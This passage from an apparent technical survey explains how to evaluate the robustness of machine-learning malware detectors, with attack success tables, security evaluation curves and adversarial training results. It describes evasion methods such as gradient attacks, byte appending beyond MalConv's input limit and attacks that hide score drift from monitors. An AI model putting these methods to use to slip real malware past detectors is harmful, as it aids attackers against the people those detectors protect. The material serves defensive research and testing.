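The false positive rates differ, so the table isn't a fair ranking. These rates can't explain all the differences in robustness, though, because ICNN had the highest rate and was no harder to evade than the undefended network.

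### Why PAD-SMA had looked much stronger

In *PAD*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) had reported far better results for PAD-SMA. On Malscan, none of their 15 adaptive gradient attacks succeeded more than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on the number of changes. These attacks took the adversary detector into account, so a lack of adaptation can't explain the difference.

The original results already showed that the gradient attacks were missing many changes that worked. The 16.55% figure leaves out mimicry attacks guided by several benign applications. These attacks make malware resemble a benign application and need only the model's answers, not its gradients. With 30 benign applications to choose from, they succeeded 46.32% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could have made the same changes.

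Five of the gradient attacks were "orthogonal", designed to fool one model without disturbing the other. All five left accuracy on malware at 99.65%, the same as with no attack. Li, Cui and colleagues attribute this to PAD-SMA's design, but the later findings suggest that the attacks themselves had failed.

The next table compares success rates against PAD-SMA in the two studies. The PGD variants differ in the norm they use to scale each step.

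| Attack on PAD-SMA, no limit | 2023 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-ℓ₁ | 15.13% | 69.14% |
| PGD-ℓ₂ | 4.10% | 79.90% |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 0.55% | 75.52% |
| Mimicry | 46.32% | 67.20% |
| Best gradient attack | 16.55% | 94.56% |

The PGD attacks in the 2023 study ran for 100 to 500 steps with simpler rounding. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran theirs for 10,000 steps, used prioritised rounding and tuned the settings for each defence.

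Better optimisation may not explain the whole gap, because the success rate of mimicry, which uses neither gradients nor rounding, also rose by about 21 percentage points. The later version of mimicry may have had more benign applications to imitate, or more freedom to change features. The 2023 study did not let attacks remove manifest features such as permissions, whereas Jafari and Shameli-Sendi don't specify which features their attacks could remove. If σ-binary could remove permissions, some of its success came from a looser budget. The comparison within the 2025 study is more reliable. In that comparison, σ-binary beat the next-best attack on PAD-SMA by almost 15 percentage points.

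Li, Cui and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for confidence. PAD's training aims to give the attack's objective a single peak, so that a gradient attack cannot get stuck on a lower one. If this works, they prove that after T steps the attack's remaining distance from the best possible value of its objective is at most

exp(−r × T/n)

of the distance at the start, where n is the number of features and r is a constant no greater than 1. But with 10,000 features and 100 steps, this is at least exp(−0.01), or 0.99. The proof therefore guarantees that the attack closes only 1% of the gap, and guaranteeing 99% would take about 46,000 steps even in the best case. An attack may do much better than its guarantee, but the proof is no reason to trust a 100-step test. Their measurements on Malscan also showed that the objective did not have the required shape everywhere.

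The σ-binary attack assumes full knowledge of the defence and works only in feature space, and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not build any altered applications.

Li, Cui and colleagues built applications for three of their attacks. Of 100 applications chosen at random from Malscan, 76 passed an automated behaviour check before any changes, and between 58 and 65 passed afterwards. The loss might be different for σ-binary, which makes different changes. But even if a quarter of its evasive vectors had no working application, its success rate against PAD-SMA with no limit on changes would still be about 71%.

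### Signs that an attack has failed

Most checks for failed attacks come from research on image classifiers. Pintor and colleagues identify six ways a gradient attack can fail, each with a sign that software can detect.

| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or causes an error | Approximate the faulty component when computing gradients |
| Misleading gradient | Tiny random changes to the input shift the loss by 10% or more | Average the loss over many nearby points |
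| Success thrown away | The attack finds an evasive sample but returns a later one that fails | Keep the best sample |
| Search stopped too early | The loss is still improving at the end | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Wrong target | The sample fools a stand-in but not the full defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Search stuck | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

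They found the third problem in the PGD code of four widely used software libraries, so choosing a well-known attack is not enough to ensure a strong test. Cinà and colleagues tested two libraries' versions of the same attack on image classifiers and scored each by how close it came to the best results from any attack. One version scored 90.9% and the other 26%.

#### Larger budgets

An attack's success rate should never fall as the budget grows, because every change allowed with a budget of 10 changes is also allowed with a budget of 20. A drop means the attack is missing changes it could have made. This check is useful for fixed-budget attacks, which run separately at each budget. It can't reveal a problem with a minimum-change attack like σ-binary, because the number of files evaded with at most k changes cannot fall as k rises.

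An attack on an image classifier should succeed every time if it has no limit, since it can replace the whole picture. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) lists this as one of several checks, which it credits to earlier work by Athalye and colleagues. For malware, the check applies only if the attacker may change every feature, and so could copy the vector of a benign application that the detector accepts. If the attacker can only add features, some malware may remain detectable whatever the attacker adds. In the six-feature example, an application that scored 3.5 would still score 0.5 after the attacker added all three harmless features.

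If σ-binary was free to change every feature, an evasive vector existed for every application, so the attack on PAD-SMA failed to find one for at least 5.44% of them. PAD-SMA's small advantage over AT-MaxMA with no limit on changes (an attack success rate of 94.56% versus 96.62%) could then come from remaining weaknesses in the attack.

#### More steps and different attacks

Running an attack for longer should not change the result much. Pintor and colleagues test this by tracking the lowest loss found so far, L̂, and computing how much of the total improvement came in the last ten of T steps:

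D = |L̂(T) − L̂(T − 10)| / (largest L̂ − smallest L̂)

They treat the search as unfinished if D is 1% or more. When they increased one attack from 10 steps to 100, the accuracy of the image defence under test fell from 48% to 0%. A low D alone does not show that an attack is strong, because the loss also stops improving when the attack gets stuck.

If more steps make an attack weaker, something is wrong. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that in the original tests of Sabre, another defence, a 100-step attack did worse than a single-step one. Li, Cui and colleagues saw a similar pattern with some of their oblivious attacks on Android detectors. Accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the attacks continued, because the attacks first made small changes that the adversary detectors missed and then larger ones that they caught. Keeping the sample that worked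 best against the full defence would have prevented the recovery.

Under two more of the checks credited to Athalye and colleagues, white-box attacks should do better than black-box ones, and gradient attacks should do better than gradient-free ones. PAD-SMA's original results failed the second check by a wide margin. At least one gradient-free attack is worth including in any test, even if it is expected to be weak, because it doesn't depend on gradients that a defence may have masked.

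Passing all these checks does not prove that a defence is robust. Pintor and colleagues compare the checks to software tests, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

### Combining attacks file by file

Different attacks often succeed on different files, so a tester should run several and keep the best result for each file. The numbers in this invented example are the fewest feature changes each attack made to evade detection.

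| File | Attack A | Attack B | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Failed | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | Failed | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| **Success with up to 10 changes** | **40%** | **60%** | **80%** |

Reporting only the stronger attack would give a detection rate of 40%, when the two attacks together show that it is at most 20%. All the attacks must follow the same rules about which features they may change. If the budget also limits queries, the combined result has to count the queries from every attack.

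*AttackBench* (2024) applies this idea on a large scale. It compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks on image classifiers and found that very few outperformed the rest. As Cinà and colleagues explain, the benchmark combines the results of all the attacks into an estimate of the best possible attack, then scores each attack by how close it comes to that estimate. Every attack gets the same query budget, so none can score higher just by using more computing.

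The estimate is only as good as the attacks in the collection. The σ-zero attack was among the best on images, yet on PAD-SMA it succeeded 79.64% of the time, compared with 94.56% for σ-binary. A tester using yes/no malware features should therefore include attacks designed for such features, as well as the strongest attacks from image benchmarks.

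## Comparing attack strength across budgets

Once a tester has the smallest successful change for each file, they can calculate the detection rate at any budget. Plotting that rate against the budget gives the security evaluation curve. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes another way to produce the curve, by repeating a fixed-budget attack with increasing limits to see how gradually detection declines.

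A single point on the curve can mislead, because an attack may do well at one budget and badly at another, as Cinà and colleagues note. Comparing whole curves avoids this problem, but the curves of two detectors can cross, and the tester then has to decide which budgets matter before calling either detector more robust.

### Formulas for the curve

Suppose a test set contains n malicious files, and let mᵢ be the smallest change that makes file i evade the detector. If the detector misses the unaltered file, mᵢ = 0. If no attack succeeds, mᵢ is infinite. The detection rate at budget ε is

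D(ε) = (number of files with mᵢ > ε) / n

D(0) is the ordinary detection rate without an attack. In the same notation, the attack success rate at budget ε is

S(ε) = 1 − D(ε) / D(0)

Large random changes might also lower the detection rate, so a falling curve alone doesn't show that an attack works better than random changes. *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (2019) included random additions as a control. The detection rate on 28,874 malware samples dropped to 9.9% when a white-box attack added 12 calls to system functions, but adding calls at random did not lower it.

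Another common summary is the median size of the smallest change that evades the classifier. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi calculate it over successful attacks only, which can make a defence look weaker than it is. When their attack ignored the adversary detectors, it failed on almost 97% of files against PAD-SMA. The median over the remaining files was 2 features, compared with 4 for each of the other four defences with such a detector, so PAD-SMA looks the easiest of the five to evade. Counting failures as infinite solves the problem, because PAD-SMA's median would then be infinite.

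### The area depends on the largest budget

To summarise a whole curve in one number, testers often use the normalised area under it, up to a largest budget E:

A(E) = (1/E) × ∫₀ᴱ D(ε) dε

An area of 1 means the detector catches everything at every budget up to E. If the tester has tested only a few budgets, the trapezoid rule approximates the area by joining neighbouring points with straight lines and adding up the areas below them.

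If the tester has the smallest change for every file, the area has an exact form. Each file stays detected until the budget reaches mᵢ, so

A(E) = the average over all files of min(mᵢ, E) / E

The area is therefore the average smallest change divided by E, where any change larger than E counts as E. For four files with smallest changes of 3, 8, 15 and 40 features, the same detector and attack give an area of 0.775 if E is 10 and 0.165 if E is 100.

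The choice of E can also reverse a ranking. The next table gives invented results for two detectors.

| Changed features | A detects | B detects | Area for A up to this budget | Area for B up to this budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 85% | – | – |
| 10 | 90% | 75% | 0.925 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 30% | 60% | 0.665 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 10% | 45% | 0.43 | 0.61 |

Detector A's average detection rates over the three intervals are 0.925, 0.60 and 0.20, so its area up to 100 features is (10 × 0.925 + 40 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.20) / 100 = 0.43.

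Detector A has the larger area under its curve up to 10 features, and B has the larger area up to 100. With straight lines between the points, the curves cross at about 23 features, but the areas up to E don't become equal until E is about 43. If the tester stops at a budget between those two values, A has the larger area even though B detects more malware at that budget.

Such reversals happen in real tests. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi found that AT-MaxMA resisted attacks better than PAD-SMA at budgets of 10 and 50 features but slightly worse with no limit. In the benchmark by Ponte and colleagues, the boosted trees scored 0.80 for robustness and BBDnn, a neural network that reads raw bytes, scored 0.79. BBDnn was more robust than the trees only after the attacks had injected a few megabytes, so a test that stopped earlier would have favoured the trees more clearly.

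The tester should therefore choose E before seeing the results, based on what a real attacker could change, and publish the curve along with the area. Budgets in bytes need care because they cover a wide range. If the axis runs to 5 MB, the first 4,096 bytes make up less than 0.1% of it, and a detector that fails after 100 changed bytes gets almost the same area as one that fails after 4,000. A logarithmic axis, which gives equal space to each tenfold increase, would show the difference.

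The area also depends on where the curve starts. Cinà and colleagues warn against using it to compare models whose accuracy differs before the attack. Dividing by D(0) removes this difference and gives A and B areas of 0.46 and 0.72 up to 100 features. But it also hides how much malware each detector missed before the attack, so it is best to report D(0) as well.

Another measure locates the main drop in detection instead of averaging over the whole curve. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026), from a neighbouring field, defines a breakpoint as the smallest tested budget at which the attack has achieved at least half of its total gain. The breakpoint doesn't show how far detection falls. It is 50 features for both A and B, although A loses 85 percentage points of detection in total and B loses only 40. The paper also assesses a curve's shape only when the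 total gain is larger than the noise expected from the sample size, which is a sensible rule for malware tests too.

### Why curves collapse, decline slowly or level off

If detection collapses at a small budget, the classifier's verdict usually depends on a few features that the attacker can easily change. In the tests by Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, half of the evasions of the undefended network changed four features or fewer, and the attack succeeded every time with a budget of 20.

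Ponte and colleagues found that ResNet18, an image classifier adapted to malware, similarly failed against the two weakest attacks in their benchmark, one that overwrites part of an old header and one that inserts a small block of content. They explain that arranging a file in rows of pixels places unrelated bytes next to each other, and that a solid block of new content easily disrupts the patterns the network detects.

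Detection rate can decline slowly as the budget grows for two reasons. The files may differ widely in how far they score above the threshold, so the attack succeeds first on those closest to it, or each extra change may have less effect than the one before. MalConv is a good example of the second. Each of its filters keeps only its strongest response, so bytes added at the end affect the score only if they produce a stronger response than the original content.

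Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, compared attack strength across budgets on three versions of MalConv, each trained on different data. Their attack appended bytes to a file and adjusted them in one step, using the model's gradient. For each version, they ran the attack on 400 malware files that it had detected.

| Bytes appended | Trained on 8,598 files | Trained on EMBER | Trained on 12.5 million files |
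|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 26% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 33% | 71% |

For the model with the most training data, the first 500 bytes raised the attack's success rate by 13 percentage points, while the last 5,000 raised it by only 19. Appending random bytes never worked on any of the models.

The model trained on the fewest files has the flattest curve. Its drop from 2% to 1% in the table amounts to about four files, so it is probably noise. The model would still be a poor choice because its accuracy was 73%, compared with 89% for the model trained on the most files. It was also the easiest to evade with bytes copied from benign programs (9% success at 10,000 bytes, against 1% or 2% for the others).

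The position of the bytes also matters. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) found that MalConv's output was much more sensitive to the first bytes of a file than to later ones. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) reports that an appending attack needed up to 10 KB to evade MalConv, because the appended bytes had to offset the high score contributed by the file's header.

#### When a plateau is not robustness

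When the curve of evasion rate against budget levels off, the remaining files are often out of reach of that particular attack but not of others. Suciu and colleagues estimated that 13% of malware files were already larger than MalConv's input limit, so an attack that only appends bytes can't affect MalConv's verdicts on them, however large the budget.

The success rates in the table don't include this effect, because Suciu and colleagues attacked only files smaller than 990,000 bytes. If the attack succeeded equally often on all files below the limit and never on larger ones, the 71% success rate would fall to about 62%.

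BBDnn reads only the first 102,400 bytes of a file. Ponte and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of its robustness, since much of the injected content could fall outside that range. *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (2020) treats such a limit as a weakness, because the detector also can't see malicious content beyond it. The same limit can therefore cause a plateau against one kind of injection and make another attack easy.

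Plateaus also appear when a search gets stuck or runs out of queries, or when the rules forbid the changes that would work. A tester can separate these causes by recording how many of the changed bytes the detector reads, running the attack longer, and trying a different type of change on the files that are still detected.

A detection rate has to include the files that resist the attack, because they are why the success rate levels off as the budget grows. *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) measured its attack budget in rounds. The best setting, three rounds, succeeded on 69.88% of all samples. Excluding samples that the attack could not improve raised the success rate to as much as 97%.

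### A budget sweep for attacks that hide drift

Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, consider an attacker who has to evade both a classifier and a monitor that tracks the distribution of its scores. A sudden shift in that distribution, or drift, can mean that something about the incoming files has changed, so an attack that lowers many scores at once could be detected this way. Acharya and Zhang therefore added penalties to the attack's objective to keep the altered samples similar to the originals.

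The attacks targeted a neural network trained on BODMAS, a dataset of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows programs. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and could change all 2,381 features, whereas Yang and colleagues had allowed changes to only 17 of them. The features were standardised, so a budget of 0.1 allowed each one to move by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. The attacks changed only feature vectors and produced no working files.

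The table shows the success rate with no penalty and with three penalties. The KL penalty compares the relative sizes of the features before and after the attack, the ℓ₂ penalty measures straight-line distance, and the MMD penalty compares whole groups of samples.

| Budget | No penalty | KL | ℓ₂ | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.10% | 2.92% | 2.61% | 3.10% |
| 0.01 | 3.50% | 3.23% | 2.63% | 3.48% |
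| 0.02 | 5.24% | 4.53% | 2.71% | 4.99% |
| 0.05 | 22.37% | 17.69% | 2.85% | 17.43% |
| 0.1 | 72.04% | 52.73% | 3.09% | 58.48% |
| 0.2 | Not reported | Not reported | 3.51% | 94.91% |

These success rates count all the malware that the classifier labels benign after the attack, including any it already missed before the attack. The attack without a penalty also scored 3.10% at a budget of 0.0005, a tenth of the smallest in the table. The successes in the first row are therefore probably mostly ordinary classification errors, and the attack has little effect until the budget reaches about 0.02.

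Every column tests the same classifier, which fails almost completely in the bottom right corner. The column for the ℓ₂ penalty makes it look very robust because the penalty keeps the curve flat. Moving all 2,381 features by 0.2 gives a distance of 0.2 × √2,381, or about 9.8. The part of the objective that rewards evasion averaged about 6.6 at the smallest budget, so the penalty for using the whole budget could exceed the reward for evading the classifier.

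The ℓ₂ attack's success rate fell as the budget grew, from 3.09% at 0.0005 to 2.61% at 0.005, which is another sign of a problem. Using the best result from any attack at each budget, the detection rate is at most 28% at 0.1 and about 5% at 0.2.

Acharya and Zhang also varied the number of steps. With a budget of 0.1 and no penalty, success rose from 21.71% after 10 steps to 71.76% after 50 and then barely changed. Each step moved a feature by at most 0.005, so ten steps could move it by only 0.05, half of the budget. The success rate after ten steps almost matches the 22.37% in the table for a budget of 0.05. The extra steps helped mainly by letting the attack use its full budget, so these results don't establish a law of diminishing returns from computing. Before plotting success against computing time, a tester should check that the number of steps times the step size is at least as large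 as the budget.

### When the simpler attack wins

More computation does not always make an attack stronger. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, compared two transfer attacks at eight budgets. One was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every feature by the full budget in a single step. The other was PGD with ten smaller steps.

Alevcan and colleagues attacked a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, using a neural network trained to imitate it. They took 9,693 training files and 1,195 test files from the 2018 version of EMBER and reduced each to 30 standardised features. They changed only the feature vectors and acknowledge that they did not turn the altered vectors back into valid programs. Some features are yes/no flags or whole-number counts, so many of the altered vectors probably match no program.

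FGSM did better than PGD at every budget. Alevcan and colleagues suggest that PGD adapts too closely to the stand-in network, while FGSM's cruder single step finds a direction that also works on the forest. This is plausible, but PGD also made smaller changes at the same budget. The budget limits only the largest change to any one feature, and PGD's changes were on average 21% smaller in straight-line distance. The last column of the table gives an estimate of FGSM's success rate with changes as small as PGD's, interpolated from FGSM's published results.

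| Budget | PGD | FGSM | FGSM with changes the size of PGD's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.0% | 18.9% | – |
| 0.02 | 19.7% | 23.2% | 21.6% |
| 0.03 | 24.4% | 28.6% | 25.4% |
| 0.05 | 27.8% | 32.1% | 30.3% |
| 0.075 | 32.5% | 38.9% | 34.6% |
| 0.10 | 36.2% | 45.4% | 39.7% |
| 0.15 | 43.7% | 52.9% | 47.8% |
| 0.20 | 45.2% | 52.7% | 52.9% |

FGSM still leads, but at budgets from 0.02 to 0.15 its lead shrinks from 3.5–9.2 percentage points to 1 to about 4 points, so much of its advantage there came from making larger changes. At 0.20 the lead stays at almost 8 points because FGSM had already levelled off.

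The success rates in the table are also too high as measures of evasion. They include every wrong verdict after the attack, on benign files as well as malicious ones, and the forest was wrong on 11.8% of files even before the attack. The detection rate, which covers only malware, fell at a budget of 0.15 from 89.3% to 47.5% under FGSM and to 56.4% under PGD. If the malware missed before the attack stayed missed, FGSM succeeded on about 47% of the malware the forest had previously detected, and PGD on about 37%.

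The results are reason enough for a tester running transfer attacks to include a simple one, which takes very little compute. They come from one pair of models, so they don't show that single-step attacks are generally better.

We can't compare these figures directly with Acharya and Zhang's, although both studies state budgets in standard deviations. A budget of 0.1 per feature allows a total Euclidean change of about 4.9 across 2,381 features but only 0.55 across 30.

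### Comparing attacks that use different units

If both attacks produce files, a tester can convert their changes to edit distance, as Ponte and colleagues did. Some edits are much easier to make than others, so it helps to plot detection rate against distance separately for each type of change, then draw a combined curve that takes the lowest rate at each distance.

Edit distance can't be used to compare attacks that use different kinds of resources, such as bytes and queries. The tester can instead report each resource on its own axis. Suppose attack P evades a detector on 60% of files with 1 KB of changes and 500 queries, and attack Q does the same with 100 KB and 50 queries. Neither is stronger overall, because P suits an attacker who has to keep files small and Q suits one who can make few queries. An attack is clearly stronger only if it succeeds at least as often while using no more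 of either resource and less of at least one.

Acharya and Zhang used drift as a second axis for comparing attacks. They measured it with the population stability index, which compares the share of scores in each range before and after an attack. A higher value means the attack is easier to notice.

| Attack | Budget | Success rate | Drift index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.1 | 72.04% | 0.511 |
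| KL | 0.1 | 52.73% | 0.378 |
| MMD | 0.1 | 58.48% | 0.299 |
| ℓ₂ | 0.1 | 3.09% | 0.076 |
| MMD | 0.2 | 94.91% | 0.333 |

At a budget of 0.1, the MMD penalty beats the KL penalty on both measures. Acharya and Zhang call the ℓ₂ penalty the most promising and describe MMD as more detectable, but they base this mainly on results at a budget of 0.0005, where no attack has much effect. At larger budgets, the ℓ₂ attack is hard to notice largely because it hardly ever evades the classifier.

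The simplest option is to fix one resource and vary the other, as Ponte and colleagues do by varying the size of the change under a fixed query limit. This gives an ordinary curve, but a larger change gives the attack more bytes to optimise with the same number of queries, so the curve may level off because the search is too short. Repeating the test at the largest change size with more queries would show whether this had happened. For gradient attacks, Cinà and colleagues count calculations of both the model's output and its gradient. By that count, ten steps of PGD require about ten times as many calculations as FGSM.

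### Is there a scaling law?

In some areas of machine learning, researchers fit equations that predict performance from the amount of data or computing. A similar equation for evasion attacks would let a tester measure attack success at small budgets and predict it at large ones. A search of research papers from 2025 onwards found several that tested malware classifiers across a range of budgets, but none that fitted an equation relating attack success to budget, queries or computing. The search was narrow, so such an equation may exist elsewhere.

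The existing sweeps suggest that simple extrapolation would fail. In the study of drift, doubling the budget from 0.01 to 0.02 multiplied the success rate without a penalty by 1.5. Success at 0.1 was 72%, but it would have been about 13% if every doubling had the same effect. A straight line through the results at 0.05 and 0.1 would reach 171% at 0.2. By contrast, Suciu and colleagues found the largest gains per byte at the start.

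A usable equation would need to allow for both patterns and for a plateau. One candidate is

S(ε) = P / (1 + (ε₀/ε)ᵏ)

where P is the plateau, ε₀ is the budget at which success reaches half of P, and k controls how sharply it rises. With three unknown values, this curve would fit almost any sweep of four or five budgets reasonably well, so a good fit would prove little.

A convincing test would need the smallest change that let each of several thousand files evade the detector, and the number of queries and computing time each attack took to first succeed. Files that never evaded the detector would have to stay in the data, recorded with the largest budget tried, because dropping them would remove the plateau. The attacks would have to produce working programs and run until more steps no longer helped. Researchers could then fit the equation to the smaller budgets and check its predictions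 at budgets ten times larger, on several detectors and with more than one kind of attack.

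## Testing defences trained on attacked samples

Adversarial training adds attacked files, with their correct labels, to a detector's training data to raise its security evaluation curve. A tester can easily overestimate the detector's robustness by rerunning only the attack that produced those files, because a real attacker can use a different one.

### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to make the loss L, a measure of error, as small as possible on files x with labels y. Adversarial training also counts the loss on the worst version of each file that an attacker could make:

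min over θ of Σ [ λ × max over x′ in P(x) of L(f(x′, θ), y) + (1 − λ) × L(f(x, θ), y) ]

P(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the training budget allows. The number λ, usually 0.5, sets the weight of the attacked files relative to the ordinary ones.

In the six-feature example, an attacker with two additions lowers the score most by adding the settings screen and the widget, which takes it from 2.0 to −0.5. Suppose the loss on malware with score f is ln(1 + e⁻ᶠ). These two additions maximise that loss, and training then takes one gradient step of size 0.5 towards minimising it on the attacked application. The step raises the constant and the weight of every feature present by 0.31. The attacked application now scores about 1.06, so the classifier detects it.

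The same step also changes the scores of benign applications. The score of the legitimate messaging application, with its text-message permission and settings screen, rises from −1.0 to −0.07. A second step would raise it to 0.32, causing a false alarm. The formula includes ordinary files to pull such scores back down.

After a third step, the camera would help the attacker more than the widget would, so the original attacked sample would no longer be the worst case. Adversarial training therefore has to keep generating new attacked samples against the current model instead of reusing old ones.

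Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, applied this method to MalConv. They started from an already trained model and repeated four steps:

1. Take four ordinary files from the training set, and four more that the attack is able to alter.
2. Attack the second four, using the current model to choose changes that preserve what each program does.
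3. Keep the altered files when the search reaches its limit, whether or not they evade the model.
4. Calculate the loss on all eight files with their correct labels, and update the model.

The search in the second step only approximates the maximum. If it misses the most damaging changes, the model never trains on them.

### Why each training sample is expensive

The attack in the second step takes only a few gradient calculations for an image classifier, but much more work for a malware classifier. Two of the attacks that Lucas and colleagues used must first disassemble the program to recover its instructions. They then go through the program one function at a time, look for equivalent code, and keep only the versions that move the model towards the wrong answer.

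One of these attacks took an average of 4,424 seconds per file when it could make 200 passes through the program. Training once through the data took 55,000 batches, each with four attacked files, so the attacks alone would have taken about 31 years on one machine.

Lucas and colleagues made training on attacked samples practical mainly by stopping each attack after one to ten passes. They also fixed slow parts of the code, which cut the average time for five passes from 2,116 seconds to 132. They ran more than 140 attacks in parallel on 13 servers. Training then took between one and ten days.

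The attacks worked only on unpacked 32-bit Windows programs that the disassembler could process and that the original model classified correctly with high confidence. Of the dataset's 278,316 files, 126,009 qualified. The defended model therefore never trained on attacked versions of packed or borderline files.

### The same attack in training and in the test

The three attacks change different parts of a program. In-place replacement swaps or reorders instructions without moving the code around them. Displacement moves blocks of code elsewhere and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect. The appending attack adds a new section of optimised bytes at the end of the file.

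Lucas and colleagues tested every model on the same 100 malicious files. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and up to 200 passes or optimisation steps per attack. They reset each model's threshold to give a 0.1% false positive rate. For displacement and appending attacks, they averaged the results over file-growth limits of 1%, 3% and 5%.

Training on the same type of attack gave these results at the best settings:

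| Attack | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 90% | 5% |
| In-place replacement | 26% | 6% |
| Appending | 84% | 30% |

These are large improvements, and the attacks changed real program files instead of vectors. But the researchers picked the best settings from dozens of trained models using the same 100 files, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The test used only files smaller than 512 KB that the original model had detected with high confidence, so it left out borderline malware.

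The result for in-place replacement is also weak evidence that the defence works, because the attack failed on 74% of the files even without a defence.

Random changes made poor training samples. Training on random displacements lowered the success rate of the real displacement attack from 90% to only 78%, while training on optimised displacements lowered it to 13% under similar settings. Random in-place replacements gave no protection and took longer to produce than optimised ones.

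### Cheap attacks in training, strong attacks in the test

Short displacement attacks are mostly good enough for training, which matters to a tester because long attacks take so much computation. The table shows how often displacement attacks of up to 200 passes succeeded against classifiers trained on much shorter versions.

| Passes per training sample | Average time per sample | Success of the full attack |
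|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 90% |
| 1 | 28 seconds | 30% |
| 3 | 45 seconds | 16% |
| 5 | 63 seconds | 13% |
| 10 | 101 seconds | 9% |

The first pass accounts for three-quarters of the improvement. Extra passes helped more against in-place replacement, whose success rate fell from 26% to 18% after training with one pass and to 7% after training with ten. Lucas and colleagues suggest that several passes combine different kinds of replacement in ways that a single pass cannot.

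Training with a smaller budget also worked well. Models trained only on displacements that enlarged the file by at most 1% resisted displacements of up to 5% about as well as models trained on all three sizes.

With the appending attack, training on larger changes made the model worse. When the training set included files enlarged by 3% and 5% as well as 1%, the model's detection of unaltered malware fell from 96% to 17%, because keeping false positives down to 0.1% required a much stricter threshold. The appending attack then succeeded 94% of the time, more often than against the undefended model. A tester who had kept the old threshold might have missed this failure.

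Lucas and colleagues take the displacement and 1% appending results as a hint that attackers cannot easily defeat the training by using a larger budget. The experiment supports this only for training at 1% and testing at 5%, and provides no evidence about a budget of 100%. On a 512 KB file, 5% growth is about 26 KB, whereas the *MiniMal* attack could add ten times the file's original size.

Longer training mattered more for unaltered malware than for attacked files. After 10,000 batches of displacement training, the attack's success rate had fallen to 21%, and the remaining 45,000 batches lowered it only to 14%. Over the same period, detection of unaltered malware recovered from 89.8% to 94.8%. A test that stopped early would have exaggerated how much the defence reduced this detection rate.

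### Attacks left out of training

The next table shows the results of each kind of training against each attack after 55,000 training batches. The displacement and in-place rows are averages over several training settings, so they differ from the best results above. The last column gives the detection rate for unaltered malware at a 0.1% false positive rate.

| Training | Displacement succeeds | In-place replacement succeeds | Appending succeeds | Unaltered malware detected |
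|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| Displacement | 14% | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| In-place replacement | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95% |
| Appending, 1% growth | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |

Training on displacement attacks helped against in-place replacement almost as much as training on in-place replacement itself, but training on in-place replacement gave little protection against displacement. One likely reason is that displacement inserts new bytes chosen to mislead the model, as appending does, while in-place replacement only rewrites existing instructions.

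The model trained on all three attacks looks like the best compromise, but it was less effective against attacks it had not been trained on. Lucas and colleagues tested it against other manipulations, including adding and renaming sections. It detected 49% of the attacked files on average, compared with 23% for the original model. These attacks therefore evaded it about half of the time, while none of the three used in training did so more than 21% of the time on average. Some of the new manipulations occasionally broke the program, so the share of working malware that evaded detection may be lower.

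The 49% is the most useful figure in the study for someone deciding whether to rely on the defence, because it is the only one that shows how the model trained on every available attack performs against attacks left out of its training.

### Training on files that do not run

Running so many attacks takes a lot of processor time, even with the shortcuts. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) put the time per attacked sample in earlier work at 5 to 4,424 seconds. They estimated that training one model took 12 to 463 days of processor time, and that attacking the trained model to measure its robustness took another 1 to 35 days.

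Their alternative, GreedyBlock, drops the requirement that training files still work. It finds the parts of a file that most influence the model and replaces them with bytes chosen to make the model misclassify the file. The result usually isn't a valid program, so no attacker could use it, but producing it doesn't require disassembling the file or searching for equivalent code.

An earlier version, Greedy, changed bytes scattered throughout the file. It gave some protection against all three attacks but greatly reduced ordinary detection. GreedyBlock groups the changes into one to five continuous blocks, which is closer to what displacement and appending do. It alters one file in each batch instead of half the batch, and it uses dropout, which randomly blanks out some of the model's inputs during training so the model cannot depend on a few bytes.

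The next table gives the most robust model for each kind of training. "Worst case" is the highest success rate among seven attacks: in-place replacement, displacement at three budgets, and appending at three budgets.

| Training | Worst case | Unaltered malware detected | Training time (million seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 96% | – |
| In-place replacement | 94% | 96% | 29.5 |
| Displacement | 71% | 93% | 10.1 |
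| Appending | 80% | 87% | 0.5 |
| All three | 33% | 91% | 15.0 |
| Greedy | 79% | 76% | 0.2 |
| GreedyBlock | 17% | 96% | 0.9 |

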